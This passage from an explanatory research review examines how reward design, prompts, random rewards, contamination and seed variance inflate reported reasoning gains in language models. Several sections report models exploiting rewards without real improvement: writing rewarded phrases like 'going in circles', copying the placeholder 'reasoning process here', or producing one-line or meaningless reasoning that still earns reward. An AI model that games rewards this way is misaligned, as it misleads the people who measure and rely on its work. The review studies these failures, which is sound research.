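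SARL also works for open-ended requests, which have no correct answer to check. On WildBench, a collection of such requests from real users, SARL with GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's score from 29.9 to 39.0. Another language model awards these scores, and the gain depends heavily on which model is used. It was 9.1 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 1.8 with a newer Claude model.

### Scoring the parts of an argument

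Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, treat the chain of thought as an argument, using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A small classifier labels each sentence by its role, such as claim, evidence, warrant (the reason the evidence supports the claim) or monitoring (a comment on how the reasoning is going). The score is

0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity is higher when sentences' labels match approved combinations. Transition coherence compares good moves, such as from a warrant to a claim, with bad ones, such as from one monitoring sentence to another. With 8 good moves and 2 bad ones out of 20, the score is ½ × ((8 − 2)/20 + 1), or 0.65. TRACE therefore favours a check that is followed by a good move and penalizes a string of doubts, whereas a simple count of checks would reward both.

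Kim and Yang trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already reasons at length, on the GSM8K word problems. With rewards for accuracy and length, its score rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. Adding TRACE raised it to 84.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data, the score rose from 55.8% to 57.9% without TRACE and to 59.9% with it. Both trained models had the same length reward, meant to keep their responses similar in length, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the higher scores with TRACE.

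The experiment did not include a model trained for accuracy alone. The starting model solved three-quarters of the problems, so all four sampled responses to a question would often have been right. In those cases, the model without TRACE could learn only to write more, and GRPO's normalization would have magnified even small differences in length. The model without TRACE may therefore have done worse than one trained for accuracy alone.

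TRACE also failed without a reward for accuracy. Used alone, it led the model to write a single claim with minimal evidence. With the length reward added, the model wrote well-organized reasoning that was irrelevant to the question.

### Rewarding steps for their effect on the answer

*Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (Dong and Fan, 2025) bases its MAX-Flow reward on the network's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The reward treats these weights as the capacities of pipes that run from the question, through the reasoning steps, to the answer. A program calculates the greatest flow the pipes could carry, then measures each step's importance by how much the flow drops when that step is removed.

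The reward is 1 minus the share of total importance held by the most important quarter of steps. With eight equally important steps, the top two hold a quarter of the importance, so the reward is 0.75. If two of the eight hold all of it, the reward is 0. MAX-Flow therefore favours reasoning that spreads importance evenly across steps, although a good solution may depend on one key idea.

Dong and Fan started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Kim and Yang. They first fine-tuned it on 500 solutions with each step labeled, which raised its average score on three mathematics tests from 55.9% to 56.7%. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the average was 58.1% with MAX-Flow and 56.3% with an accuracy reward. Length does not explain the difference, because the two models' correct responses on MATH500 were about equally long, at 1,830 and 1,859 tokens.

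But the difference is smaller than the stated error of about 2 points on each average, and MAX-Flow did best on these same tests at step 150. The accuracy reward was also a weak baseline, since the model's average fell to 55.2% by step 250. DeepScaleR, which other researchers trained from the same original model with far more reinforcement learning, also reached 58.1%.

DRER, from He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable. The program measures the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens with the chain of thought and without it. The reward is

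tanh(log-probability with reasoning − log-probability without reasoning)

where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If reasoning raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward is 0.44. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, the reward is −0.72. DRER adds this to a reward for format and correctness, with the same points as *Logic-RL*, and weakens the updates from unusually short or long responses.

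He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M with DRER on LogicTree, their own collection of deduction problems, and its accuracy rose from 13% to 60%. Most of that gain could have come from the ordinary reward. They report that DRER improved on the ordinary reward while producing shorter responses, but they show the accuracy comparison only in charts. On other tests, they compared the trained model only with the starting model. On AIME 2024, for example, the score rose from 12.8% to 16.5%.

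It is also unclear whether DRER rewards sound reasoning. In a sample response printed in the paper, an unnamed model writes six generic lines, such as "Identify the conditions and implications in each statement," and then gives two correct answers without any deduction. DRER rewards such text if it makes the correct answer more probable.

The measure can also penalize reasoning that reaches the correct answer. On LogicTree problems that the starting model solved both with and without reasoning, the reasoning lowered the correct answer's log-probability by an average of 4.76. The measure gives a drop of that size a score of almost −1.

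### Steering the model towards a habit

Rewarding a habit has no effect until the model shows it. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) presents Ctrl-R, which makes rare habits appear during training while rewarding only correct answers.

For each response, the program picks a habit and a list of phrases that usually signal it. For backtracking, these include "let me go back" and "try another way". Before each token, a small auxiliary model estimates, for each possible next token, how likely the response is to include one of the phrases later. The program multiplies the language model's probabilities by these estimates until one of the phrases appears.

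Steered responses differ from what the model would normally write, so the program adjusts how much the model learns from each one. It weights each response by the ratio of its probability without steering to its probability with steering, raised to the power of 0.2. A response that steering made 1,000 times more probable gets a weight of about 0.25. With a power of 1, that weight would be 0.001, and the model would learn almost nothing from the response. A power of 0 would give forced nonsense the same weight as natural reasoning.

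The researchers also tested rewarding the same habits directly by giving one extra point when the answer was right and the response contained a phrase from the list. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 32.58 | 54.89 |
| Outcome reward and bonus for phrases | 32.88 | 55.28 |
| Outcome reward with steering | 33.85 | 56.27 |

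The bonus added only 0.3 to 0.4 points. The models rarely worked backwards or considered alternatives, so the bonus for those habits rarely applied. They learned to write phrases about overthinking, such as "going in circles", but the accuracy of responses with these phrases barely improved.

In a separate experiment with a model that answers questions about images, the bonus raised the average score across six tests by 1.4 points, and steering raised it by 2.6. But the bonus lowered the score on one of the tests, HallusionBench, by 4.3 points.

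Steering did better than the bonus in both experiments, but its gains are modest and depend on the settings. With the smaller language model, powers of 0 and 1 both gave lower scores than the outcome reward alone. For the language models, the researchers used each method's best result across training checkpoints, which tends to inflate every method's score.

### Do the habits cause the success?

Many of these rewards began with a correlation between a feature of the reasoning and correct answers. In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues found that responses containing "verify" scored higher than those without it, while responses containing "recheck" scored lower. A model may recheck more often when a question is hard, so these correlations don't show that verifying helps or rechecking hurts.

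Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 30% accuracy. It rechecks 10 of the easy questions and 60 of the hard ones, and rechecking doesn't change its accuracy. Of the 70 responses with a recheck, 27 are right, or 39%. Of the 130 without one, 93 are right, or 72%. Rechecking looks very harmful even though it has no effect. Even if rechecking raised accuracy on hard questions to 40%, the responses with a recheck would still look much worse.

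The same problem affects the evidence for TRACE. Kim and Yang found a correlation of 0.74 between TRACE scores and accuracy across seven models and 39 tests. Differences between tests can explain this correlation, because a hard test may produce both hesitant reasoning and wrong answers. The correlation was at least 0.78 within each model, which rules out differences between models as the explanation. Kim and Yang also chose their lists of good and bad moves partly by how well the moves correlated with accuracy, which would make the correlation look stronger than it is.

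Comparing responses to the same question would remove the effect of difficulty, but a model might still check more when an attempt is already going badly. The best test is to change the habit and see what happens. Priming did this and helped on Countdown. With Ctrl-R, the responses that needed the strongest steering were the least accurate, and some contained gibberish around the required phrase. In an October 2026 test, inserting "Wait" by fixed rules also failed to reproduce the gain from training. Forcing or rewarding a phrase that signals a useful habit does not necessarily produce the habit.

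The results for SARL, TRACE, MAX-Flow, DRER and Ctrl-R all come from the groups that developed them. The priming study has inspired further work, including *SkillFactory*. *SkillFactory* rearranges a model's own responses into examples of checking and retrying, then fine-tunes the model on them before reinforcement learning. This extends the idea to habits that the starting model lacks, but it does not repeat the original experiment.

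## How much of the gain remains when the starting model is tested fairly?

The remaining gain is often much smaller than the reported one. In two widely discussed experiments with Qwen models, giving the starting model a better prompt cuts the reported gain on MATH500 by about two-thirds. On small tests such as AIME, many reported gains are no larger than the differences between repeated runs of a single model.

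### How a starting model gets too low a score

The experiments on format showed that a model that is able to solve a problem can still fail it because it rambles, puts its answer where the grading program does not check, or reaches the output limit. A base model may also need a few worked examples in the prompt to show what kind of response the test requires.

Sampling settings also affect scores. The main one is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which works well for some models but lowers the scores of others.

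Reinforcement learning can fix several of these problems as a side effect, because researchers often train the model with the same prompt, answer format and length limit that they use in the test. The trained model has then had hundreds of steps to adapt to the test conditions before it is scored, while the starting model has had none.

Liu and colleagues tested two untrained models on MATH500 with four prompts. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with each prompt, and shows how large the prompt's effect can be.

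| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's prompt for R1-Zero | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own prompt | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| The question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |

Both models did best with no instructions at all, which is odd because a base model should tend to continue a question rather than answer it. When Liu and colleagues gave several base models bare questions, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time, whereas the Llama and DeepSeek models needed a suitable prompt to answer reliably. They suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen models on questions joined to their answers. If so, the models had in effect already had some instruction tuning, and an unfamiliar prompt disrupted what they had learned. Liu and colleagues also found that a badly matched prompt can destroy a model's ability to reason, which reinforcement learning then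 rebuilds.

Wang and colleagues reported that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a gain of 37.6 points. But the starting model scored 61.8% when given only the questions. The gain over that score is 11.8 points, and their format-only run scored only 3 points above it.

### A review of seven papers

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including several that used random rewards or no external reward. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with the scores in Qwen's official releases or in standardized evaluations by other researchers. They found that most of the papers reported starting scores so far below these figures that it was unclear how much the training had helped. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in the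 official or standardized evaluations.

The review put Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH500 at 64.3%, compared with about 49% in one of the seven papers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* had independently measured 63.6%. Alibaba's official figure was 55.4% with four worked examples, but it covered the full MATH collection, not the 500-problem subset.

A summary of the review, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the suspected fault in each paper. The starting models for RENT, the method that rewards confidence, had trouble with the answer format used for GSM8K. With the usual boxed format, the score before training was higher than the score after it. INTUITOR, which also rewards a model's certainty, did not beat its starting model's official score with worked examples. Three other papers, including the one-example study by Wang and colleagues, appear to have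 used temperatures at or near zero. One of the three tested Qwen3 models, for which Qwen's documentation warns against a temperature of zero.

A better prompt or temperature might also raise the trained model's score, leaving the gain unchanged. Testing this requires running both models under the same improved conditions, but the reviewers relied on published numbers. They also acknowledge that comparing a trained model tested without examples to a starting model given examples is not entirely fair. The review is therefore good evidence that the papers had not established their gains, but weaker evidence that there were no gains.

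Adding examples to a prompt takes almost no effort. If it helps as much as the training did, the gain is not evidence that the training improved reasoning.

An unsuitable format can also lower the trained model's score. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained their models to use "think" and "answer" tags, partly because their other tasks used the same layout. They warn that on tests unlike the training data, the trained models can score lower than the starting model does with a boxed answer.

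### Training with random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, the best-known of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the reward carries no information about the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
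|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

An earlier abstract, which Chandak and colleagues quote, reported different gains for every reward except the random one, including 28.8 points for rewarding correct answers and 16.4 for rewarding boxed answers.

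Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards also beat the format reward, although that ranking depends on when training stops. At step 150, the model trained with the format reward had reached 71.4% and the one trained with random rewards 65.0%. By step 300, the format-reward model had fallen to 63.2% and the random-reward model had risen to 70.8%.

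Shao and colleagues used questions on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Many of these wrong answers were close to the right one, so a response could earn the reward with mostly correct reasoning. The response also had to state an answer that the grading program could read, so the reward may also have taught the model to format its answers.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models and found that most of these gains did not appear in other model families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except, in some cases, the random one. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when the reward depended on the correct answer. The Llama models gained little from random or wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. Many studies of structure rewards use only Qwen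 models, so they could have credited the structure reward with a gain that a random reward would also have produced.

The choice of prompt also accounts for much of the result. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.4% with the opening sentence "Let's solve this using Python". *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the Spurious Rewards team, reported that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's own prompt, to about 69%. Liu and colleagues measured the same score, 69.0%, with the question alone. Compared with that 69% baseline, random rewards added less than 2 points and correct rewards added 9.5.

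Those differences are approximate, because the two groups used different test settings and the trained scores come from Qwen's own prompt. The follow-up reports that the random-reward findings held with several prompts. It also raises a problem for getting a fair starting score. No researcher would choose placeholder text in advance, and picking the best of many prompts after seeing the test results favours the starting model. A fairer procedure would choose a prompt for each model using separate problems, then test each model once.

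### Reasoning in code

If rewards are random, a right response is as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so the updates should cancel out on average and have no effect. This holds even if most of the rewarded responses are right, because most of the penalized ones are then right too.

Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior that training could make more common. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 responses, although it could not run the code and instead predicted the output. Its answers were correct in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in about 95% of its responses.

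If accuracy with code and accuracy without code had each stayed constant, this change would have raised the total score to about 60%, which accounts for only about half of the observed gain. Something else must have improved too. Shao and colleagues mention that training also reduced repetition, which would help the model reach an answer.

Researchers tested the role of code by rewarding models for using or avoiding Python. A reward for including the word "python" raised the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models. A format reward, given for a boxed answer, stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when the response also had to contain no Python. A reward for correct answers still helped without Python, so it taught the model something beyond the use of code.

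Writing code hurts other models. Starting the response with the sentence about Python lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2% and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%. Almost all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain from training came on problems where it stopped writing code. Training seems to have moved each of the two Qwen models towards the approach that already worked better for it.

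### Does the algorithm favour what the model already does?

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can favour one approach over another because GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move, which is known as clipping. In their runs, the limit was 20% above or below the probability at sampling time.

Inside that range, random pushes up and down cancel out. Once a token's probability rises above the range, GRPO discards further upward pushes but still applies downward ones. Below the range, it does the opposite. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the range runs from 0.016 to 0.024, so a small rise triggers the downward pressure. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Common tokens therefore avoid the downward pressure, and the model tends to do more of what it already did.

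When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though some runs improved by chance. They gave the clipping explanation more prominence in the February 2026 revision of their paper. They also write in the new abstract that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without "genuine capability improvements".

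Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found further evidence that the algorithm matters. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards using RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms designed to follow the average effect of the reward more closely, its accuracy stayed flat. With GRPO, accuracy rose in one run and fell in another. They also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two equally good options, and it shifted probability towards whichever option was more probable at the start.

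*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the paper argues that the bias from clipping is too small to guide learning and that random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* instead emphasizes the model's existing strength. A model that is usually right produces few wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce, so training does less damage and is more likely to help.

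### Had the models seen the test?

Another possibility is that Qwen had memorized some of the test problems, and training made them easier to recall. This is known as contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on huge amounts of text from the internet, where benchmark problems appear alongside their solutions.

To test whether models had been trained on the MATH500 problems, the researchers gave them the first 60% of each problem and asked them to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The exact ending of a problem is hard to guess from its beginning, so Qwen's training data almost certainly included many of them. On a new test that could not have been in that data, only training with correct rewards gave steady gains.

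The AIME results support the same conclusion. On the 2024 exam, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, written after the models' training cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so memorized answers do not explain all of its accuracy. When they retold the problems with a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have memorized types of problems and ways to solve them, as well as particular answers.

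### Random rewards outside Qwen

Neither clipping nor contamination fully explains the results in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Mao, Yu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its development, using newly generated arithmetic problems so the model could not have memorized the answers. Early checkpoints barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Later ones improved when rewarded for correct answers but not when rewarded at random. Random rewards improved the model in some runs, but only at checkpoints saved after the developers had started training it on more carefully selected and task-focused text.

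In one experiment, the researchers trained an earlier and a later checkpoint on exactly the same responses with exactly the same random rewards. They repeated this 16 times for each source of responses. The later checkpoint gained more on average whichever checkpoint had written the responses:

| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
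| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The same number of right answers earned a reward by chance for both checkpoints, so that number cannot explain the difference between them. The model's earlier training must have affected how it responded to the same updates.

Results varied widely between runs. In the group with an average gain of 4.5 points, one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. A researcher who did only one run might report either a very large gain or no effect from random rewards, depending on the run. This may partly explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit for OLMo.

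Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on its own line, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training prompts contained no mathematics to learn from, but they let the model practise following the instruction, including its answer format.

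*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the explanation remains open, because the experiments used different prompts, models and forms of clipping. The explanations can also each be partly right. Clipping may strengthen a model's existing habits, which help only if pretraining made them useful, and contamination can make the benefit look larger. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly links such surprising results to how well a model already suits the task.

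Shao and colleagues recommend testing a new reward on several model families and comparing it with format and random rewards. Few experiments on structure rewards have included a random reward. VeriLogic did, and its random reward produced most of the gain that came from rewarding the answer and format.

### How much scores vary by chance

Even with a fair prompt and a clean test, scores vary by chance. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the program draws. They report that pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds, most on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They call this a standard deviation, but sampling alone cannot produce one above about 9 points on a 30-problem test, so the higher figures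 are probably the gap between the best and worst runs.

The size of the problem follows from the size of the test. For a model that solves a share p of n problems, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A model with 20% accuracy on AIME solves six of the 30 problems. The standard error of that score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points, which is about two problems. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores at this level is 10.3 points, or about three problems, so two equally good models would differ by more than that in roughly a third of comparisons.

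Comparing models on the same problems and averaging several attempts at each problem both reduce this error somewhat. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. But more runs cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 problems, which may suit one model better than another.

Test settings also affected scores. Changing the temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least probable tokens, shifted them by up to 8. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

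Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models under standard conditions. The table shows AIME 2024 scores for four models that other groups trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using reinforcement learning.

| Model | Originally reported | Retested |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| OpenRS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 |

Every score fell, and OpenRS3 lost 17 points, or about five problems. The improvements that remained were within the starting model's normal variation between runs. The original scores were therefore poor evidence that the training helped, though it may still have had an effect, since a test this noisy can miss a real gain of several points.

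Models trained directly from Qwen2.5-Math base models showed larger gains, but they often still scored below the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The researchers name Open-Reasoner-Zero, which Hu and colleagues trained without a separate format reward, as a consistent exception that performed competitively. Supervised fine-tuning gave more reliable gains across tests, and many of the models trained with reinforcement learning did noticeably worse on the newer AIME 2025.

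Results also vary from one training run to another. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the single problem that Wang and colleagues chose, it reached 54.8% on MATH500. The checkpoint released by Wang and colleagues scored 71.2% on the same test. The two groups used slightly different training settings. Testing one trained model many times would not reveal this kind of difference. Researchers would have to repeat the training, which takes much more compute, and few of the papers on structure rewards do so.

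### Looking inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues tracked what changed inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as they trained it on mathematics with GRPO. They scored each response for strict accuracy, lenient accuracy, and whether it used the required answer tags.

Over a short training run, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, and use of the tags rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Lenient accuracy changed much less. Strict accuracy rose mainly because the model began to format answers it could already find so that the program would count them.

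To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to be active for a recognizable kind of text. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from the starting model and all the later checkpoints, so that a given feature represented the same thing in all of them.

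Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the model's last layers. Features for arithmetic symbols, the markers around formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps became more active. Features for the people, objects and units in the problems, and for connecting phrases, became less active. About 86% of the total increase happened in the first 50 training steps.

This shows only that the features changed along with the scores. To test whether the features caused the improvement, Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the starting model's internal activity while it wrote, a technique called steering. The table compares the results.

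| Model | Strict accuracy | Use of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 60.0% |

In this experiment, steering reproduced the whole gain even though the steered model had no reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, around 80%. Adding random directions of activity did not have the same effect, and stronger steering eventually lowered the scores.

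Longer training had a larger effect. When the researchers trained the model for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model used the tags in 98.3% of its responses, and strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, so strict scoring no longer missed any correct answers because of their format. The rise in lenient accuracy is therefore better evidence that the model had improved at solving the problems.

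The 10.8-point gain is suggestive but not conclusive. The reported scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, in which case the gain would be 13 more correct answers and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores would be about 6 points. The gain also doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training corrected the model's answers to 29 GSM8K problems, but the starting model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

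Du and colleagues found features related to arithmetic reasoning. Removing them from the trained model sharply reduced its accuracy, while removing formatting features or random ones had almost no effect. But adding the arithmetic features to the starting model recovered only a small part of the gain. A fixed adjustment was enough to make the model format its answers properly, but not to make it calculate better.

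## On which tasks does written reasoning add nothing?

Written reasoning adds little or nothing when a model can do a task in one step, such as finding an object in a picture, or when the questions follow a pattern simple enough to learn directly. It helps most when the model has to work out intermediate results before it can answer, but even then it adds nothing if the model has not learned to write those results down.

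Sometimes training fails to beat the starting model, as when a better prompt removes most of the reported gain. In other cases, training beats the starting model by a wide margin, but the model would have improved just as much without writing any reasoning. The higher score then shows that the model has learned the task, but it is not evidence of better reasoning. To find out whether the reasoning helped, researchers have to train the same model to answer immediately and compare the results.

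### Measuring whether the reasoning matters

Yu and colleagues at Stanford University defined two measures of a chain of thought in April 2026. One of them, causal importance, measures how much the model's answer depends on the chain of thought. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24, and writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. The researchers would cut this text short after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it gives to 408. If that probability stays low until the text is nearly complete, the answer depended on the text. If it is high from the start, the answer was already determined before the model wrote anything.

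The score is

causal importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

where pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With base-2 logarithms, its maximum is 1. If the probability of 408 at four evenly spaced points is 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.95, the score is 0.43. If it is 0.93, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.95, the score is below 0.001.

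Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning makes sense by itself. A program deletes the answer from the text, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, follows what remains, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if it reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. "Work out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, then add them" leads to 408 with or without the question. "Multiply the two numbers carefully" can't be followed without the question because it leaves out the numbers.

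Whether a model needs its chain of thought is a separate question from whether people can follow it. The model might settle on an answer immediately and then write out a clear calculation that it didn't need. It might also depend on notes too vague for anyone else to follow.

Neither measure shows whether the reasoning is valid. In one sample from the paper, a trained model finds the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x| by treating it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has an area of 4.5. The region is actually a square with diagonals of length 3, whose area is also 4.5. A reader could follow this invalid argument to the right answer, and the model may well have relied on it. The outcome-trained model in the PRoSFI experiments also often reached right answers through invalid steps.

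### Forty tasks, with and without reasoning

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO and an outcome reward on 40 tasks from the Reasoning Gym library, using 20,000 examples of each. They chose tasks that the starting model could sometimes solve, and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Training with an outcome reward was about as likely to weaken the link between reasoning and answer as to strengthen it. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning that cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the model's answers.

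Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where accuracy improved by less, sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks. Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (0.57), but not significantly with gains in causal importance.

In the samples for a task that applies a series of operations to a grid of numbers, the model listed the operations without carrying them out. In those for Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the cells, it wrote a single sentence of reasoning, which was that the player needs to solve the puzzle. A Llama model trained on the same task copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its prompt.

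The researchers then trained the model again on the same tasks, with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned first finished about 5 points less accurate, on average, than the ones that didn't. On tasks where at least one measure had ended higher, they finished about 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the measures reflect a real difference between the tasks, since they came from one set of training runs and predicted the outcome of another.

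The model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on most tasks. With 7 billion parameters, sufficiency generally rose, but causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks. Switching the training algorithm to the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues proposed produced equally uninformative reasoning on five tasks.

Reasoning mattered more in difficult mathematics. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. An accuracy gain of 50 points is therefore not a sharp boundary.

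### Two ways to make the reasoning matter

The scores may be low because these tasks don't need written reasoning, or because the model never learned to write any that was useful. To test which, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, including rotating a grid of numbers, counting the 1s in a binary number and solving small sudoku puzzles. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning from worked solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the answer section, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The table gives the approximate final scores.

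| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy improved too, reaching roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of worked solutions, compared with a plateau of around 30% without them. So written reasoning had added nothing on these tasks because the model didn't know how to use it. The solutions may also have taught the model how to do the tasks, since a stronger model, o3-mini, wrote them. A control that fine-tuned the model on o3-mini's answers alone would help separate the two effects.

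The other remedy, which needs no worked solutions, adds either the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the outcome reward. As mentioned earlier, these two rewards made little difference to accuracy. To save computing time, the researchers measured causal importance at only ten points in each response. Rewarding one property generally improved the other as well. A model could have raised its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers removed passages that paraphrased the question and found that the gain remained.

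On tasks where the starting model almost always failed, these rewards did not reliably raise accuracy. They also don't prevent nonsense, because an answer can depend on the text before it even when that text is meaningless. When asked for the fewest swaps that would make a string of 1s and 0s alternate, a model trained with the causal importance reward wrote two lists of unexplained numbers and answered 557.

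### Questions about what people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, including when they are wrong. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look for it in the basket because she didn't see Anne move it. Harder versions nest one belief inside another, as in "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" These questions seem to require keeping track of who saw what, so written reasoning seems likely to help.

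In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 of these questions. One was the 7B-1M model that *Logic-RL* started from. The reward was also much like that of *Logic-RL*: 1 point for the right format or −1 for the wrong one, and 2 points for a right answer or −2 for a wrong one. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the correct answers to the same questions, without any reasoning. The table shows accuracy on Hi-ToM, a test with up to four levels of nested belief.

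| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.33 | 70.83 | 81.00 |
| 1.5B | 40.67 | 79.17 | 80.50 |
| 3B | 39.17 | 81.17 | 87.00 |
| 7B | 52.17 | 83.33 | 87.33 |
| 7B-1M | 40.67 | 84.50 | 86.50 |

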